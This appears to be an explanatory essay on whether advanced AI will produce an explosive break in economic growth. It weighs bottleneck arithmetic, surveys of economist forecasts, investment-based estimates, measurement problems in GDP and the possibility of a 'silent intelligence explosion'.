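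Economic theory fairly clearly allows for a visible break in growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and describes models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth itself accelerates. It also cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2024 gave explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They acknowledged that regulation, physical limits or failure to control AI could prevent such growth.

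The bottleneck argument is that output depends on the tasks AI cannot do. As in a job where AI takes over nine of ten necessary tasks, people can move to the work that remains, but output then stops growing until someone improves that work. If the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and AI does its share at no cost:

output multiplies by 1 ÷ (1 − share of work AI takes over)

| Share of work AI takes over | Output multiplies by | Extra growth a year if this takes 20 years |
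|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 99% | 100 | 26% |

A bottleneck therefore limits how far output can rise, but it need not prevent a visible break along the way. If AI took over nearly all work within 20 years, growth could pass Christiano's 19% even if humans still did the last 1%. If it took over half the work over 50 years, the extra growth would be only 1.4% a year. The calculation favours high growth because it assumes that computing costs nothing and that displaced workers can all do the remaining work.

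Much of the disagreement among economists is about how large a share of work AI will take over, and how soon. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used wider estimates of what AI could do and got 0.5 to 1.3 points. Acemoglu judged that most of the tasks exposed to AI were of low value or not yet reliably automatable. More capable AI would weaken that judgement, but businesses would still need customers, buildings, energy and permits.

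### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey by Karger and colleagues that separates what people expect of AI from what they expect it to do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average.

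Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

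They then forecast average yearly growth in American GDP over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Group | Overall forecast, 2030 | Overall forecast, 2050 | If progress is rapid, 2030 | If progress is rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
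| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The AI in the rapid scenario would probably meet Karnofsky's detailed definition, yet the median economist expects it to bring growth no faster than in the 1990s. Economists gave three main reasons. New technologies take decades to spread, as electricity did. An ageing population, trade wars and other troubles will slow growth. Power plants, chips and data centres take years to build.

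The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than about their overall forecast. Their typical range for growth by 2050, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result, was 1% to 7%. Even 7% is far below 19%, though some AI experts forecast growth above 10%.

Growth of 3.5% would leave the American economy 25% bigger in 2050 than the overall forecast implies, but people might take a long time to notice the change. Suppose recessions and recoveries typically push growth two percentage points above or below its average in any one year. An analyst would then need about 16 years of data to be reasonably sure that the average had risen from 2.5% to 3.5%, and longer if the date of the break were unknown. A rise to 5.3% would take about two years to confirm, and a rise to 19% would be obvious within the first year.

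Job losses from AI would also be hard to see if they were spread evenly over time. If progress is rapid, economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. Spread evenly until 2050, that is about 400,000 a year, while ordinary lay-offs and closures eliminate around 30 million a year.

The survey has two weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited. It also ended before the AI advances of autumn 2026, which might have led participants to give the rapid scenario a probability above 14%. But by a rough calculation, even raising that probability to 50% would only move the economists' overall forecast for 2050 from 2.5% to about 2.9%. To predict a historic break, they would have to change their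 minds about how very capable AI affects an economy. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts is also about this effect, rather than about how fast AI will improve.

Investment data suggest faster growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimated the growth that would justify companies' spending on AI. They got an expected long-term rate of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Their method assumes that companies invest to maximise their value. If companies are overoptimistic, or are spending mainly for fear of being left behind, the estimate is too high. Railway investors in the 1840s also spent heavily before a crash.

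Wachter and Wachter's result also makes interest rates harder to interpret. The Stanford lab tracks rates because an approaching boom should push them up, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. But in this model, safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point, because the risk that the boom never comes makes safe investments more attractive. The absence of a large rise is therefore weak evidence that investors expect ordinary growth.

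Ege Erdil gave newer estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on 27 November 2026 published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation by then would remove most of the human bottlenecks that the surveyed economists expect to last, though neither estimate is a forecast of GDP.

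### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". The signers warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that the resulting transformation could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures two days later. The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

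The statement gives no growth rate or probability, so a signer can believe that such a transformation is unlikely but worth preparing for. Acemoglu signed it, although he has published one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. In the accompanying release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), co-organiser Anton Korinek warned that societies may have "only a few years" to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers.

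The signers agree mainly on what to do under uncertainty. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) calls for economists, officials and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build institutions that steer it towards complementing people. That is compatible with the survey's median forecast, because an economist who expects growth of 2.5% but gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance has good reason to prepare for it.

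### AI in the growth figures so far

Most of AI's measurable effect on GDP by late 2026 came from building it. In November, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with them. An economy growing at 2% a year adds 0.3% in about two months. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

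The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money is spent on imports, which GDP excludes. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported chips and equipment, the project directly adds $3 billion to American GDP. Construction is also weak evidence of whether AI is useful, because a data centre adds to GDP while builders work on it, even if nobody later wants to use it.

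Faster research inside AI companies would be an earlier sign of explosive growth, because the argument for such growth depends on AI speeding up its own improvement. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

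Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have to do more and more of the work to keep progress steady. Removing AI would then slow the company down, but the loop would not yet be speeding up progress. A company with products to sell also has a reason to stress how much its AI contributes. The steady index is the better evidence, though it covers only the period before October.

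### What GDP would miss

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an October 2025 interview with Patel that even AI able to do most human work would leave economic growth at its usual 2%. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones on GDP and could not find it, because each spread gradually and GDP kept growing at the same rate.

Economic growth was roughly steady over the past century, but that does not mean each technology had little effect. Growth might have slowed without computers. Even at 2% a year, output doubles in about 35 years, and people may be doing entirely different work by then. AI could therefore be as important as electricity without causing a visible break in GDP growth.

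The argument that AI would not cause a visible break in growth is weaker if AI replaces people completely. In Nordhaus's example of aircraft, reducing the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot ends the dependence on pilots. Computers and phones still needed people to use them, so their history is a poor guide to machines that work without people. Whether AI causes a visible break depends mostly on how many tasks remain for people, and for how long.

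Official statistics could also understate AI's effect. In a preliminary paper, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) identify several reasons. Companies usually rent AI over the internet, and statisticians may record the payments as running costs when part of the money is really investment. GDP includes investment but leaves out what firms spend on supplies for their own production, so this can make measured GDP too low. Price indexes can also miss improvements in quality. If a subscription stays at $20 a month from one year to the next while the AI becomes twice as useful, statisticians who compare only the price will record no gain.

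Measurement errors would have to be enormous to hide explosive growth. Cheaper and better AI should help the firms that use it produce more, and much of the increase would appear in the output of ordinary goods and services. Nordhaus looked for fast productivity growth outside the computing industries as a sign of hidden gains and found none. Poor measurement could more easily hide a rise in growth of half a percentage point, which is about the size of the effect that many economists expect.

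GDP could leave out the most if AI improved before anyone sold it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls this path a "silent intelligence explosion". In it, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly, and governments suddenly face extremely advanced systems in a society much like today's. In the alternative, a "turbocharged economy", AI speeds up growth and research in many industries and puts large numbers of people out of work before the intelligence explosion.

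Researchers at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, doubt that the silent path is the more likely one. They think that today's systems are already close to being able to transform parts of the economy and that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and they expect businesses to adopt AI quickly once it is good enough. Christiano similarly argued that before anyone has AI powerful enough to double output in a year, someone should have AI that can raise growth to 50%, and companies would have a strong incentive to sell it.

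That reasoning assumes that firms have time to put useful AI to work before AI can improve itself. If AI moved from useful to self-improving within six months, most employers would still be testing the earlier version. AI companies may also keep their best systems to themselves. The models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography in December 2026 were unreleased, so no customer had yet paid for them. Even perfect GDP data would come too late to help in such a case, because a rise that began in January would first appear in figures published in late April.

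The record up to December 2026 shows signs of both paths. AI has solved famous mathematical problems but added little to measured productivity, so its abilities are well ahead of its effect on GDP. But hundreds of millions of people use it, young people in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind, and voters are arguing about data centres. If an intelligence explosion began now, people would already have noticed AI.
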